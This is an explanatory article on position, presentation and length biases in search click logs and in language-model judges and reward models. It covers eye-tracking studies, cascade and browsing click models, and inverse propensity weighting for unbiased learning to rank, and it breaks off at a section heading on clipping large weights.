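# Position, presentation and length biases in search clicks and in language-model judges

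## What do a search click and a judge's verdict have in common?

Search companies and AI developers both learn from recorded choices. A search company records which results people click. An AI developer records which of two chatbot answers a person or, increasingly, another language model judged better. Both treat the choice as evidence that the clicked page was relevant or the preferred answer was good. But a choice also depends on how the options appeared. People click the top result partly because it is at the top, and a language model may favor the answer it reads first, the longer answer, or the one it wrote itself. Researchers call such a preference a bias when no difference in quality justifies it.

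### Ranked lists and click logs

A search engine uses crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page, to collect a copy of the web, which it stores in an index. When a query arrives, the engine retrieves tens of thousands of pages that might answer it, scores a few hundred of those closely and shows the best ten or so in order of score. The score combines many measurements, called signals. Google's engineers fit most of their signals to data such as page content, users' clicks and human raters' labels, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a set of notes from the antitrust litigation over Google Search.

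The click log records what users did with the list. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016), each entry holds the query, the ranking the user saw, and a one or a zero for every result, depending on whether the user clicked it. Nearly all of these values are zeros. Commercial logs also record things such as how long a user hovered over a result and how quickly they came back from the page. Google uses part of its log to produce Navboost, a signal that measures how often users click a given page for a given query. Navboost covers the latest 13 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025).

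The older way to train a ranking system was to pay experts to rate pages for relevance. This is expensive, and it's nearly impossible for some collections, such as a person's private files, which outside experts can't easily see. Joachims and colleagues add two other drawbacks. Nobody can rate every page, so experts rate only the most promising ones, and the training data usually count the rest as irrelevant. Experts also have to guess what people meant. Someone who types "jaguar" may want the car or the cat, and a single rating has to cover both, whereas a click comes from the person who typed the query and knows which one they wanted. Gupta, Hager and colleagues (2023) write in *Recent Advances in the Foundations and Applications of Unbiased Learning to Rank* that clicks cost less than ratings and generally follow users' intent better, but are heavily biased.

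Google ran into position bias with one of its early signals, which compared how often users clicked a link with how often the results page included it. Nayak's example is the query "currency conversion". The first link may be reasonable but no better than the second, and still get clicks because it is first. A ranking built on those clicks would have kept it there. A Google engineer developed a version of the signal that accounted for position. Nayak also said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because people can easily manipulate them and they are a poor proxy for a better user experience.

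### Judges and reward models

Chatbot developers want to know which answers are good, but most open-ended questions have no answer key. Asking people is slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied the alternative of asking a strong language model, or LLM judge. They compared its verdicts with human votes, some from experts and some from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. GPT-4, their strongest judge, agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This is good evidence that a judge can stand in for a human voter on average, but it doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements are random or biased in a consistent direction.

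In the pairwise format, the judge reads a question and two answers and names the better one, or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and scores it. In the list format of *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), it reads three or more answers and picks the best.

Pairwise judging tends to agree better with people, because each answer gives the judge something to measure the other against. But it takes many more judgments. Thirty models make 435 pairs for every question, where single-answer grading needs 30 scores. Sorting would normally cut the number of comparisons, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that judges' preferences can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A, which makes sorting unreliable. Benchmark builders often reduce the number by comparing every model with one fixed baseline.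 Single-answer grading may miss small differences between two answers, and its scores can shift when the developer changes the judge model. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order of the options in a scoring rubric can also sway the judge, even with only one answer to grade.

A reward model reads a question and one answer and returns a score instead of a verdict. Developers train it on preference data, which are records of which answer won. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing judges, contrasts a pairwise judge, which weighs both answers together, with a reward model, which scores each on its own so that the higher score wins. A reward model therefore has no first or second answer to favour. It can still score long or neatly formatted answers too high, and the people or judges who produced its training data saw the two answers in some order.

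Developers use these outputs to rank models on leaderboards. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a typical case, in which GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena with answers from a different version of GPT-4. Developers also use the outputs for training, which *FairJudge* (2026) calls "preference-based alignment", adjusting a language model so that it produces more of what the judge or the reward model prefers. A developer can also have a model write, say, sixteen answers to one question and show the user only the highest-scoring one.

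The last two uses matter most for bias because the scores change what the model produces. If long answers score too high, training makes the model wordier, and picking the best of sixteen answers selects the long ones. Much the same loop keeps the currency-conversion link at the top of the search results because it was already there.

### From wins to scores

A leaderboard needs some way of turning a pile of individual wins into scores, and so does the training of a reward model. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a score, s, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two scores:

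P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap. It equals 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

Suppose answer A has a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8 and e^−0.8 is about 0.449, so A's chance of winning is 1/1.449, or 69%. In practice, people work backwards from wins to the score gap. If A wins 69 comparisons out of 100, its odds are 69 to 31, or about 2.23 to 1. The score gap is the natural logarithm of those odds (the log-odds), which is about 0.8. Developers train a reward model by adjusting it until the gaps between its scores make the recorded winners as probable as possible.

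The model has only one score per item. It can't represent circular preferences, so it treats them as the result of chance. It also has no term for how the items were presented. If A won some of its comparisons because it came first, those wins still raise A's score.

### Noise and bias

*THUIR at WSDM Cup 2023 Task 1* (2023), an entry in a competition on learning from search logs, calls clicks "biased and noisy". Bias and noise are different problems. Noise is random variation, such as when a user's finger slips or a judge gives different verdicts on the same pair on different days. It pushes results in both directions, so its effect shrinks as the data grow. If A's true chance of winning is 69%, the win rate in a sample of 100 comparisons will typically be off by four or five percentage points, and in a sample of 10,000 by about half a point.

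Bias shifts results in the same direction every time. Suppose the judge compares the same two answers but adds a constant 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever comes first, which statisticians would call an order-effect term. If A always comes first, its log-odds rise from 0.8 to 1.3 and it wins 78.6% of the time. Anyone who estimates the score gap from those wins gets 1.3 instead of 0.8. Ten thousand comparisons won't correct this, because they only measure the biased win rate more precisely, to within about half a percentage point of 78.6%.

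Every observed choice depends on the quality of the items, the way they appeared, and chance. Collecting more data of the same kind averages out chance, but separating quality from appearance requires either an assumption about how people or judges choose or a deliberate change in what they see. Search researchers began with an assumption called the examination hypothesis, under which people click only on results they have looked at and look most at the top of the list.

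Shi and colleagues used two measures to distinguish noise from bias in LLM judges. They gave a judge the same prompt three times and recorded how often it repeated its most common choice, which they call repetition stability. Then they swapped the two answers and recorded how often the same answer still won, which they call position consistency. A judge that always picks the first answer has perfect stability and zero consistency, so stability alone doesn't show that a judge is unbiased. With two options and three tries, a judge that chose at random would average 0.75 for stability, close to the minimum possible score of two-thirds. Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges and concluded that random variation did not explain the position bias of the capable ones.

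### What the names mean

Position bias is a change in the click or the verdict caused by an item's position, with its content unchanged. It can make a language-model judge favour either the first or the second answer.

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers beyond what their quality justifies. A longer answer may be better because it covers more, so preferring it is not always a bias. Similarly, self-preference bias is a judge's favouring of its own outputs beyond what their quality justifies, since a strong model's answers may deserve to win. Zheng and colleagues called it self-enhancement bias, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) treats the two names as equivalent. Length and self-preference biases are harder to measure than position bias because swapping the order of two answers leaves their content unchanged, while shortening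 an answer or rewriting it in another model's style may change its quality.

Search researchers have used "presentation bias" in at least three ways. Joachims and colleagues use it to mean position bias, the effect of an item's rank. Yue, Patel and Roehrig (2010), in *Beyond position bias*, use it for anything in the display that affects clicks, including position and the attractiveness of titles. They found evidence that more attractive titles drew extra clicks on Google's search engine. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018) uses it to mean that users can click only on what the engine showed them. Here the term excludes position and means a change in the click or the verdict that comes from how an item looks, whether that is its title and snippet on a results page or its formatting and style in a chatbot's answer. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes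 a similar bias in judges that favour superficial characteristics over genuine quality.

Research on bias in search clicks is about two decades older than research on language-model judges. Thorsten Joachims published a method for training search engines on clicks in 2002. *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell and Taylor, 2008) tested four rival explanations of position bias on a major search engine, and methods for training on clicks while correcting for position followed from 2016. The literature on judges dates from 2023. When Zheng and colleagues posted their paper that June, they wrote that nobody had yet studied the use of language models as judges systematically. A month later, at the main academic conference on search, Gupta and colleagues gave a three-hour tutorial on correcting for bias in clicks. They planned most of it around recent advances because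 earlier tutorials had covered the basics.

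## How did search researchers explain the pull of the top result?

The first result on a search page usually gets more clicks than the second. It may match the query better, since the engine tries to put the best match first. Users may also click before they have looked at the second result, or look at both and choose the first because they trust the engine's order. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using click logs alone, because the logs don't record what people looked at. Joachims, Granka and colleagues addressed this in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005) by tracking users' eyes while they searched.

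### Tracking eyes on a results page

They recruited 34 Cornell undergraduates and got usable eye-movement data from 29. Each student used Google to answer the same ten questions, typing whatever queries they liked. Five questions asked for a particular page, such as the Greyhound bus route map, and five asked for a fact, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The eye tracker recorded fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one spot for 200 to 300 milliseconds, which is when people take in most of what they read.

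The students viewed the first and second results almost equally often, but clicked the first far more. Their eyes typically reached both within two or three fixations and took much longer to reach the third. Viewing dropped again around the seventh result, because only the first five or six fit on the screen without scrolling.

The first result might still have got more clicks because it was better. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment, using software between the browser and Google to control the order of the results students saw. They recruited another 22 students and got usable eye-tracking data from 16. Six saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page reversed. When asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected anything.

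On the reversed pages, students looked further down the list, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. The average rank of a clicked result went from 2.66 to 4.03. It would have stayed at 2.66 if students had chosen purely by rank. If they had chosen purely by content, each click on a page of ten results would have moved with its result (from rank 3 to rank 8, for example), and the average would have been 8.34. Students therefore did respond to content, but rank still strongly influenced their clicks.

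The table counts the swapped pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results. Separate judges assessed how promising each result looked from its title, snippet and address.

| Order shown | More promising result | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's order | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's order | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Google's order | Neither | 9 | 1 |
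| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |
| Top two swapped | Neither | 11 | 3 |

If order had no influence, the better result would do equally well in either position. On the swapped pages, it won 15 to 1 when it came first and lost 7 to 10 when it came second. Joachims, Granka and colleagues calculated in the journal version of the study, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), that a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The first result also won 20 to 4, across both conditions, on pages where the judges had no preference.

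The groups were very small, though. The swapped pages came from about five students, and the calculation treats every page as independent evidence. One student who habitually clicked the first link could account for a good part of the gap.

### Trust bias and quality bias

In 2005 Joachims and colleagues concluded that the students in their study trusted Google to put the best result first, and they called the effect trust bias. A user with this bias judges a result more relevant because it ranks high, even after looking at the alternatives. In the journal version, they still concluded that position influences clicks, but only conjectured that trust was the reason.

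The caution was sensible, because their data also fit an explanation that requires no special trust in Google. Students may have clicked the first result because it looked good enough. Before clicking it, they had looked at the second result only 57% of the time. The tracker missed some looks (it recorded a look at the first result before only 91% of the clicks on it), but in roughly four cases out of ten the student seems to have chosen the first result without comparing it to the second. Trust might still be why they felt no need to read on.

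The second bias, quality bias, is the effect that the quality of the other results has on which result people click. The judges had ranked the results, with 1 as the most promising. In the journal version, clicked results averaged 2.10 in the judges' ranking on normal pages and 2.45 on reversed pages. Students clicked slightly worse results when the list was worse, so a click on a poor page is weaker evidence that the result is good. But the reversal also moved weak results to the top, where people click most, so position bias alone could have produced some of the difference.

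Joachims and colleagues suggested treating a click as a comparison between results rather than as a judgment that the page is relevant. If a user clicks the third result and skips the second, the user most likely saw both and probably thought the third looked better. Preferences inferred this way agreed with human judges 80.8% of the time in the first experiment, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time.

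*A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009) points out that this method only ever finds that a lower result beat a higher one, so an engine trained on only such pairs tends to learn its current ranking in reverse. To learn more from the log, researchers needed an account of how people move down the page.

### Four hypotheses on a live search engine

Craswell and Taylor tested four rival explanations for why the top result attracts clicks. To separate the effect of rank from that of relevance, they altered the rankings that real users saw and recorded how the clicks changed. Under the first hypothesis, rank has no effect and people click whatever is relevant. Under the second, some users click the top result regardless of what it is. Under the third, attention fades from one rank to the next, by the same amount on every page. Under the fourth,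 the cascade model, users read from the top and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile result.

The cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks. Two other explanations, that users click the top result indiscriminately and that their attention simply fades down the page, did not fit the data well. Under both, the second result has the same disadvantage on every page, while in the cascade model its disadvantage depends on how good the top result is.

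Chapelle and Zhang, who worked at Yahoo, found an example that shows the difference. For the query "myspace" in the UK, the right answer was uk.myspace.com. Sometimes the engine put www.myspace.com first instead, and then 97% of searches led to a click on it. When it came second, usually below the UK page, only 11% did. On average, moving from first to second place only roughly halves a result's clicks. Chapelle and Zhang tried a logistic model, which adds a constant for each rank to a result's log-odds of being clicked, much like an order-effect term. From the clicks on www.myspace.com in lower positions, the model predicted a 21% click rate in first place. It could not account for the page above having already given nearly everyone what they wanted.

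The cascade model did less well near the bottom of the page. Guo, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search*, attributed this mostly to its assumption that users click only once. In their data, from a commercial search engine in July 2008, the last click fell on the tenth result more often than on the eighth or ninth. They suspected that people read differently once they scroll to the bottom.

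### The click models step by step

All the models here start from the examination hypothesis. As a formula, it is:

P(click) = P(examined) × P(click if examined)

*User Browsing Models* (Srikant, Basu and colleagues, 2010) credits Matthew Richardson and colleagues with first proposing this, in work on predicting ad clicks, and Craswell's group with later formalizing it. The second factor is how relevant the result looks on the results page, since the user hasn't opened it yet. The models differ mainly in the first factor.

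**The position-based model.** Examination depends only on rank. If users examine rank k with probability e_k, and document d has relevance r_d, then:

P(click on d at rank k) = e_k × r_d

Suppose users always examine rank 1 but examine some lower rank only 30% of the time. A document with relevance 0.5 at the lower rank gets 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 clicks per view, while a document with relevance 0.2 at rank 1 gets 0.20. Sorting by raw clicks therefore puts the worse document first. Dividing each click rate by its examination probability gives 0.5 and 0.2 and restores the right order. Inverse propensity scoring later built on this division.

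Examination probabilities are hard to estimate because click rates also depend on relevance. A click rate of 0.15 could come from a document with a relevance of 0.5 that users examine 30% of the time, or one with a relevance of 0.3 that they examine half the time. To separate the two effects, the engine has to show the same document at different ranks. If the document gets 0.50 clicks per view at rank 1 and 0.15 at a lower rank, users examine the lower rank 30% as often. Chapelle and Zhang showed that using the average click rate at each rank as the examination probability makes attention appear to fall off too fast, because the documents near the top are also more relevant.

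The position-based model fails when clicks on a result depend on the other results on the page. Suppose two results are equally good, and the user clicks the top one, is happy with it and leaves. The second result gets no click, and in the model only its rank or relevance can explain this. The "myspace" example is an extreme case.

**The cascade model.** Examination depends on the relevance of everything higher up. The user starts at rank 1, clicks with probability r_1, and otherwise moves on to rank 2. To reach rank i, the user must have skipped every result above it:

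P(click at rank i) = r_i × (1 − r_1) × (1 − r_2) × … × (1 − r_{i−1})

If the weaker of the same two documents is at rank 1 and the stronger is at rank 2, 80% of users skip the first and examine the second, which gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 clicks per view. If the order is reversed, only 50% of users go on to rank 2, and the weaker document gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 clicks per view. The share of users who examine rank 2 therefore depends on which document is above it.

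The cascade model assumes that users click at most once per search, and that a user who finds nothing always continues to the end of the list. Real users break both rules. In the test data of Guo and colleagues, searches with at least one click averaged 1.139 clicks, but the model gives every click below the first a probability of zero. *A Comparative Study of Click Models for Web Search* (Grotov, Chuklin and colleagues, 2015) scored each model by how probable it made the recorded clicks, and the cascade model's score was minus infinity.

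Guo and colleagues fixed this with the dependent click model. After a click at rank i, the user returns to the list with a probability that depends on i, and after a skip the user always continues. This adds nine parameters for a page of ten results. The model still doesn't account for users who give up without clicking.

**The user browsing model.** Georges Dupret and Benjamin Piwowarski proposed this one in 2008, in *A user browsing model to predict search engine click data*. Examination depends on the rank and on where the user last clicked:

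P(click on d at rank i, last click at rank j) = e(i, j) × r_d

Someone who has just clicked rank 5 may well look at rank 6, while someone who last clicked rank 1 and has skipped four results since may have given up. The model therefore has a separate examination probability for every combination of rank and last click, plus one per rank for users who haven't clicked yet, which makes 55 probabilities for ten results. It allows users to click several times or stop at any point.

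Guo and colleagues noted that fitting the model takes repeated passes through the log, each much slower than the single pass needed to fit theirs. The model also does not account for what happened after a click, so a user is equally likely to examine the next result whether the clicked page was exactly right or useless.

**The dynamic Bayesian network model.** Chapelle and Zhang added the missing step. (A Bayesian network is a set of uncertain events with rules for how each one affects the others, and "dynamic" means that the rules repeat, here from one rank to the next.) Each page has two numbers. Its attractiveness, a, is the chance that someone who examines the result clicks it. Its satisfaction, s, is the chance that someone who clicked it got what they wanted. A satisfied user leaves. An unsatisfied one moves on to the next result with probability γ, which measures persistence. The chance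 of a click at rank i is the chance that the user examines rank i, times a_i, and examination runs down the page like this:

P(examine rank i+1) = P(examine rank i) × γ × (1 − a_i × s_i)

Suppose the top result has an attractiveness of 0.5 and a satisfaction (s) of 0.6, and γ is 0.9, the value that fitted best in their data. The chance that the user leaves satisfied is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the user examines rank 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If γ and s are both set to 1, the model becomes the cascade model, and that probability falls to 0.5. In the "myspace" case, the model predicted a click rate of 95% at rank 1, close to the actual 97%.

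This model still assumes that users read strictly from top to bottom, so Chapelle and Zhang excluded the roughly 3% of sessions with clicks out of order. It also doesn't account for users who find their answer in the snippet and leave satisfied without clicking. Satisfaction was also hard to estimate. Leaving out satisfaction and ranking pages by attractiveness alone lowered ranking quality by only 0.5%, which was within the range of chance. Results improved when they included clicks on things like the "next" button, which suggest that the last page the user visited was disappointing.

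### How well the models predict

Chapelle and Zhang compared their model with the cascade and position-based models on 58 million sessions. For pages that had appeared both at rank 1 and lower down, they held out the rank 1 sessions, fitted each model to the rest and predicted the click rate at rank 1. Their model did best, and the cascade model beat the position-based one. However, they could test the cascade model only on sessions with exactly one click, which suit it.

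In a broader comparison, Grotov and colleagues tested all the main models on 32 million sessions from the Russian search engine Yandex and found that none was best overall. The user browsing model was best at predicting the full pattern of clicks in a session, but among the worst at predicting click rates at rank 1. The dependent click model and a simplified version of Chapelle and Zhang's model predicted those rates best.

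None of the models recovered human relevance ratings well. One test amounts to picking a relevant and an irrelevant page at random and checking whether the model scores the relevant one higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the best models, the position-based and user browsing models, were right 58% of the time. Grotov and colleagues used the models' estimates to rank pages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.748, and sorting by each page's raw click rate scored 0.743. Chapelle and Zhang's model scored 0.719, below even the cascade model, which it had beaten in Chapelle and Zhang's own ranking test. The ranking test by Grotov and colleagues covered only 112 queries, so small differences shouldn't count for much, but an elaborate model of browsing doesn't guarantee a better ranking than counting clicks.

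A click model can disagree with human raters partly because clicks and ratings measure different things. Chapelle and Zhang found that their model's preferences contradicted those of professional raters for 20% of pairs. For the query "adobe", the obvious choice for raters was the company's home page, but most users wanted the link to Acrobat Reader, so even a model that described browsing perfectly could disagree with the raters.

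Choosing the wrong model makes the correction for position bias less effective. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2020), in *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation for Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, simulated users who followed either the position-based model or a cascade-type one, then trained rankings on the clicks with corrections based on each. The matching correction worked better in both cases. Even the mismatched correction beat using the raw clicks, which is reassuring because nobody knows which model real users follow. In practice, researchers mostly kept to the simplest one, the position-based model, which *Position bias in features* (2024) still describes as a common choice for learning to rank.

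### Looking or trusting?

In all four models, position affects only whether a user examines a result. Once a user has examined it, the chance of a click is the same at any rank and for everyone who typed the query. There is evidence against both assumptions.

Srikant and colleagues, at Google, tested the second one on ads. They chose searches where the user had clicked an ad further down, and so had almost certainly looked at the ads above it. If an ad's relevance to a query were fixed, an earlier click higher up would make no difference to whether the user clicked it. Instead, ads drew 2.69 times as many clicks, relative to what their relevance predicted, when the user had also clicked one above. This happens because people use the same query for different aims, as with "jaguar". Someone who searches for "Canon T2i" may want to buy the camera today or just read about it, and a click on one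 ad suggests that they want to buy and will find the other ads relevant too. In a model that treats relevance as fixed, the extra clicks are wrongly attributed to closer reading of the page. The test covered only ads, where buyers and browsers differ sharply, and the effect may be weaker for ordinary results.

The first assumption conflicts with trust bias. In *In Google we trust* (2007), a paper from the same group as the 2005 study, Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues reported that students favoured higher links even when the summaries were less relevant. When the rankings were degraded, the students examined the results more carefully but had less success. Trust could explain these findings, but so could a wish to save effort, and *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes both explanations. People may take a high rank as a sign that the source is reliable, or they may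 click high-ranked results to avoid going through a long list.

If people click the top result only to save effort, rank should matter because they don't look at the lower results, but if they trust the search engine, rank should matter even among the results they have looked at. In an analysis by the economists Glick and Seabright and their co-authors, rank affected clicks partly by directing people's limited attention, but mainly because the search engine's reputation substituted for the reputations of the individual websites.

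A bias that comes from a search engine's reputation can change as that reputation changes. A later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, found that trust had declined. If that is right, a correction for trust bias fitted to the students of 2005 would be too strong for clicks made a decade later.

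## How does unbiased learning to rank correct for position?

A click model estimates how relevant each page is to each query, so it needs data from many people typing the same query. That works for common web searches, but not for rare ones or for email, where no two people search the same mailbox. In 2016, Joachims and colleagues proposed using the click model only to estimate how likely users are to examine each rank, and then training the ranking system on individual clicks. They call the examination probability the propensity. Each click is weighted by one divided by the propensity of its rank, so clicks at rarely examined ranks count for more. This weighting, called inverse propensity scoring, is the core of most unbiased learning to rank.

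Statisticians have long weighted survey responses in a similar way. If a poll reaches all the older people in a town but only 30% of the younger ones, statisticians can count each younger respondent as 3.33 people.

### Weighting each click

In the earlier example, dividing a click rate of 0.15 by an examination probability of 0.3 gave the document's relevance of 0.5. Weighting does the same division one click at a time. Over 1,000 views the document gets 150 clicks, and each one counts as 1/0.3, or about 3.33, for a total of 500.

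This works without anyone seeing the same email 1,000 times, because a ranking system scores documents from their features, such as whether the query's words appear in the title. Clicks on thousands of different documents with similar features therefore average out in the same way.

Training also requires a measure of how good a ranking is. Joachims and colleagues add up the ranks of the relevant results, so a lower total is better:

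cost = sum over all documents of rank(d) × r_d

Here rank(d) is the place that a new ranking would give document d, and r_d is 1 if this particular user would find it relevant and 0 otherwise. The log doesn't contain r_d for anything the user never looked at. The estimate therefore uses only the clicked documents:

estimated cost = sum over clicked documents of rank(d) / e_k

where e_k is the propensity at rank k, the rank at which the user actually saw the document.

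The estimate is unbiased because the propensity cancels. Take one relevant document. With probability e_k the user examines it, clicks, and adds rank(d)/e_k to the estimate. Otherwise it adds nothing. On average it adds:

e_k × rank(d)/e_k + (1 − e_k) × 0 = rank(d)

That equals what the document adds to the true cost. An irrelevant document gets no click and adds nothing to either total, so the two totals match on average. The calculation doesn't require knowing whether an unclicked result was irrelevant or just unseen.

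A document's rank is one plus the number of documents that score above it. Training therefore raises the score of each clicked document relative to the others, and does so more strongly when the click came from a rarely examined rank.

### What the proof requires

The correction works only if every relevant result has some chance of being examined. If users never reach rank 50, there are no clicks there to weight. Ai, Yang and colleagues (2020) note in *Unbiased Learning to Rank* that no method trained on clicks can be unbiased in theory if users never examine some positions.

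The propensities must also depend only on things the search engine can observe. Suppose people in a hurry read less of the page and also want different results from everyone else. If the log doesn't record who was in a hurry, a single propensity per rank will be wrong for both groups.

Mistaken clicks are less of a problem. Joachims and colleagues proved that the method still finds the best ranking when users sometimes click irrelevant results, provided they do so at the same rate at every rank and click relevant results more often. After weighting, a constant error rate adds the same amount to every document's weight. Any two rankings of the same documents use the same set of ranks, so these additions raise both losses equally and can't change which is lower.

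### Estimating the propensities

Only the ratios between propensities matter, because doubling every propensity halves every weight and doesn't change which of two rankings scores better. A search engine could measure these ratios by shuffling its results and comparing click rates across ranks, since shuffling makes the average relevance the same at every rank.

Shuffling results to estimate position bias gives users worse rankings. Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, measured this effect at Google using the mean reciprocal rank, the average of one over the rank of the clicked result. Shuffling the top three results in an email search lowered it by 13.94%, and shuffling the top five in a file storage search lowered it by 31.04%.

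Joachims and colleagues ran a milder experiment on a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with the one at a random rank from 1 to 21. The original top result is equally relevant at any rank, so its click rate at rank 10 divided by its click rate at rank 1 gives the ratio of the two ranks' propensities. The smallest ratio was about 0.12, so a click at that rank counts as much as about 8.3 clicks at the top.

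The researchers smoothed the propensity estimates by blending in the overall click rate at each rank. Those click rates fall faster with rank than attention does, so the blending probably made the estimates for lower ranks somewhat too small.

Wang and colleagues swapped only neighbouring results and multiplied the resulting ratios. For example, the ratio of rank 3 to rank 1 is the ratio of rank 2 to rank 1 times the ratio of rank 3 to rank 2. Their estimates closely matched those from full shuffling. Swapping ranks 1 and 2 still lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 6.80% in email and 12.44% in file storage, but swaps further down had no clear effect.

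A search engine that has used several ranking systems has already shown many documents at different ranks for the same query. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and Joachims, 2018) uses these past differences to estimate position bias. For ranks 2 and 5, for example, it takes all the cases where one system put a document at rank 2 and another put it at rank 5 for the same query, then compares click rates at the two ranks after adjusting for how often each system was in use. Because the same documents and queries are compared at both ranks, relevance cancels, as it does in a swap.

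The method requires that the choice of ranking system did not depend on the query. If one system had handled only the easy queries, the clicks at the two ranks would come from different kinds of search. Few documents move all the way from rank 1 to rank 9, so the method combines many smaller moves. In simulations with two ranking systems, the error shrank as the log grew. It was larger when the systems were nearly identical, because few documents moved, and when they were very different, because many documents moved out of the top ten.

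Wang and colleagues also used expectation-maximization to estimate propensities from ordinary clicks, without moving any results. This standard statistical method fills in things the data don't record. It starts with a guess about the propensities and relevances, uses the guess to work out what probably happened in each search, and updates the guess to fit.

Suppose the current estimate is that users examine a rank 30% of the time, and that a document there has a relevance of 0.5. If the document got no click, the chance that the user examined it is 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.85, or about 17.6%. The new propensity for the rank is the average of these chances over all its results, with each clicked result counting as 100%. If 15% of the results were clicked, the average is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176 = 0.30, which matches the current estimate. A poor estimate would change, and the process repeats until the estimates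 stop changing.

The standard version needs the same document to appear at several ranks, which rarely happens in email search. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted relevance from the documents' features. On email, a ranking system trained with the resulting propensities scored 1.95% higher than one trained without correction. With propensities estimated from swaps, the gain was 2.14%. On file storage, neither set of propensities made a noticeable difference. The test favored the swap propensities because it also used them to weight the clicks in the evaluation.

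Agarwal and colleagues object that the method needs an accurate model of relevance, and that building one is at least as hard as the ranking problem it is meant to help solve. If the relevance model is wrong, the propensities will be wrong too.

Wang and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of training a click predictor with rank as an extra feature, then removing that feature when ranking. They kept rank from interacting with the other features, so it only added a constant to the log-odds of a click, like an order-effect term. The email rankings were 4.44% worse than those from a predictor trained without position. Because the engine usually puts relevant documents at the top, the predictor can attribute a click to the rank or to the document almost arbitrarily.

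A click requires both examination and relevance, so its probability is modelled as the product of their probabilities, and dividing it by either one gives the other. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (Ai, Bi and colleagues, 2018) uses this symmetry to learn both at once. Its dual learning algorithm starts by assuming that all ranks are equally likely to be examined and all documents are equally relevant. After each batch of searches, it uses the current examination probabilities, called propensities, to improve the ranking system, and the current relevance scores to improve the propensities.

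Dual learning is guaranteed to reach the best solution only if both learning problems have a single optimum. Ai and colleagues trained a deep neural network, which generally offers no such guarantee, but the method still worked well in their simulation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, rankings scored 0.704 without correction, 0.725 with propensities from shuffling, 0.729 with dual learning, and 0.740 when trained on human ratings.

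They also trained on 3.3 million search sessions from a commercial engine and had professionals rate the results for 100 queries. Dual learning scored 0.421 on the top ten results, against 0.358 without correction. The gap was wider for the first result alone, at 0.433 against 0.363. Training on relevance estimates from Chapelle and Zhang's click model scored 0.419 on the top ten, nearly the same as dual learning.

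### More clicks without better rankings

Simulations can show whether a correction works because the researchers know which documents are relevant. Joachims and colleagues took relevance from human ratings in a public Yahoo data set and simulated users who examined each result with probability one divided by its rank, so they always examined the first result and examined the tenth a tenth of the time. The users also clicked a tenth of the irrelevant results they examined, so about a third of all clicks were on irrelevant results.

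As the number of clicks grew, the corrected system approached the quality of one trained on the complete human ratings, while the uncorrected system stopped improving almost at once. In a related test, raising the number of clicks from 45,000 to 225,000 did not improve the uncorrected system, because its remaining error came from bias. The corrected system stayed ahead even when the researchers raised the error rate until 60% of the clicks were on irrelevant results.

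The live test, on the scientific search engine, was much smaller. Joachims and colleagues trained two systems, one with the correction and one without, on about 7,200 clicks collected over 21 days. They compared the systems by interleaving, which merges two rankings into one list and counts the clicks on each ranking's results. Each ranking gets a similar share of the good positions, so position bias largely cancels out.

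| Corrected system against | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine's hand-tuned ranking | 87 | 48 | 83 |
| The uncorrected system | 95 | 60 | 102 |

The second row is better evidence for the correction because both systems learned from the same clicks. Excluding ties, the corrected system won 61% of the comparisons in that row, a margin that would arise by chance about six times in a thousand. The result comes from only one search engine and a few hundred queries.

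### Large weights and clipping

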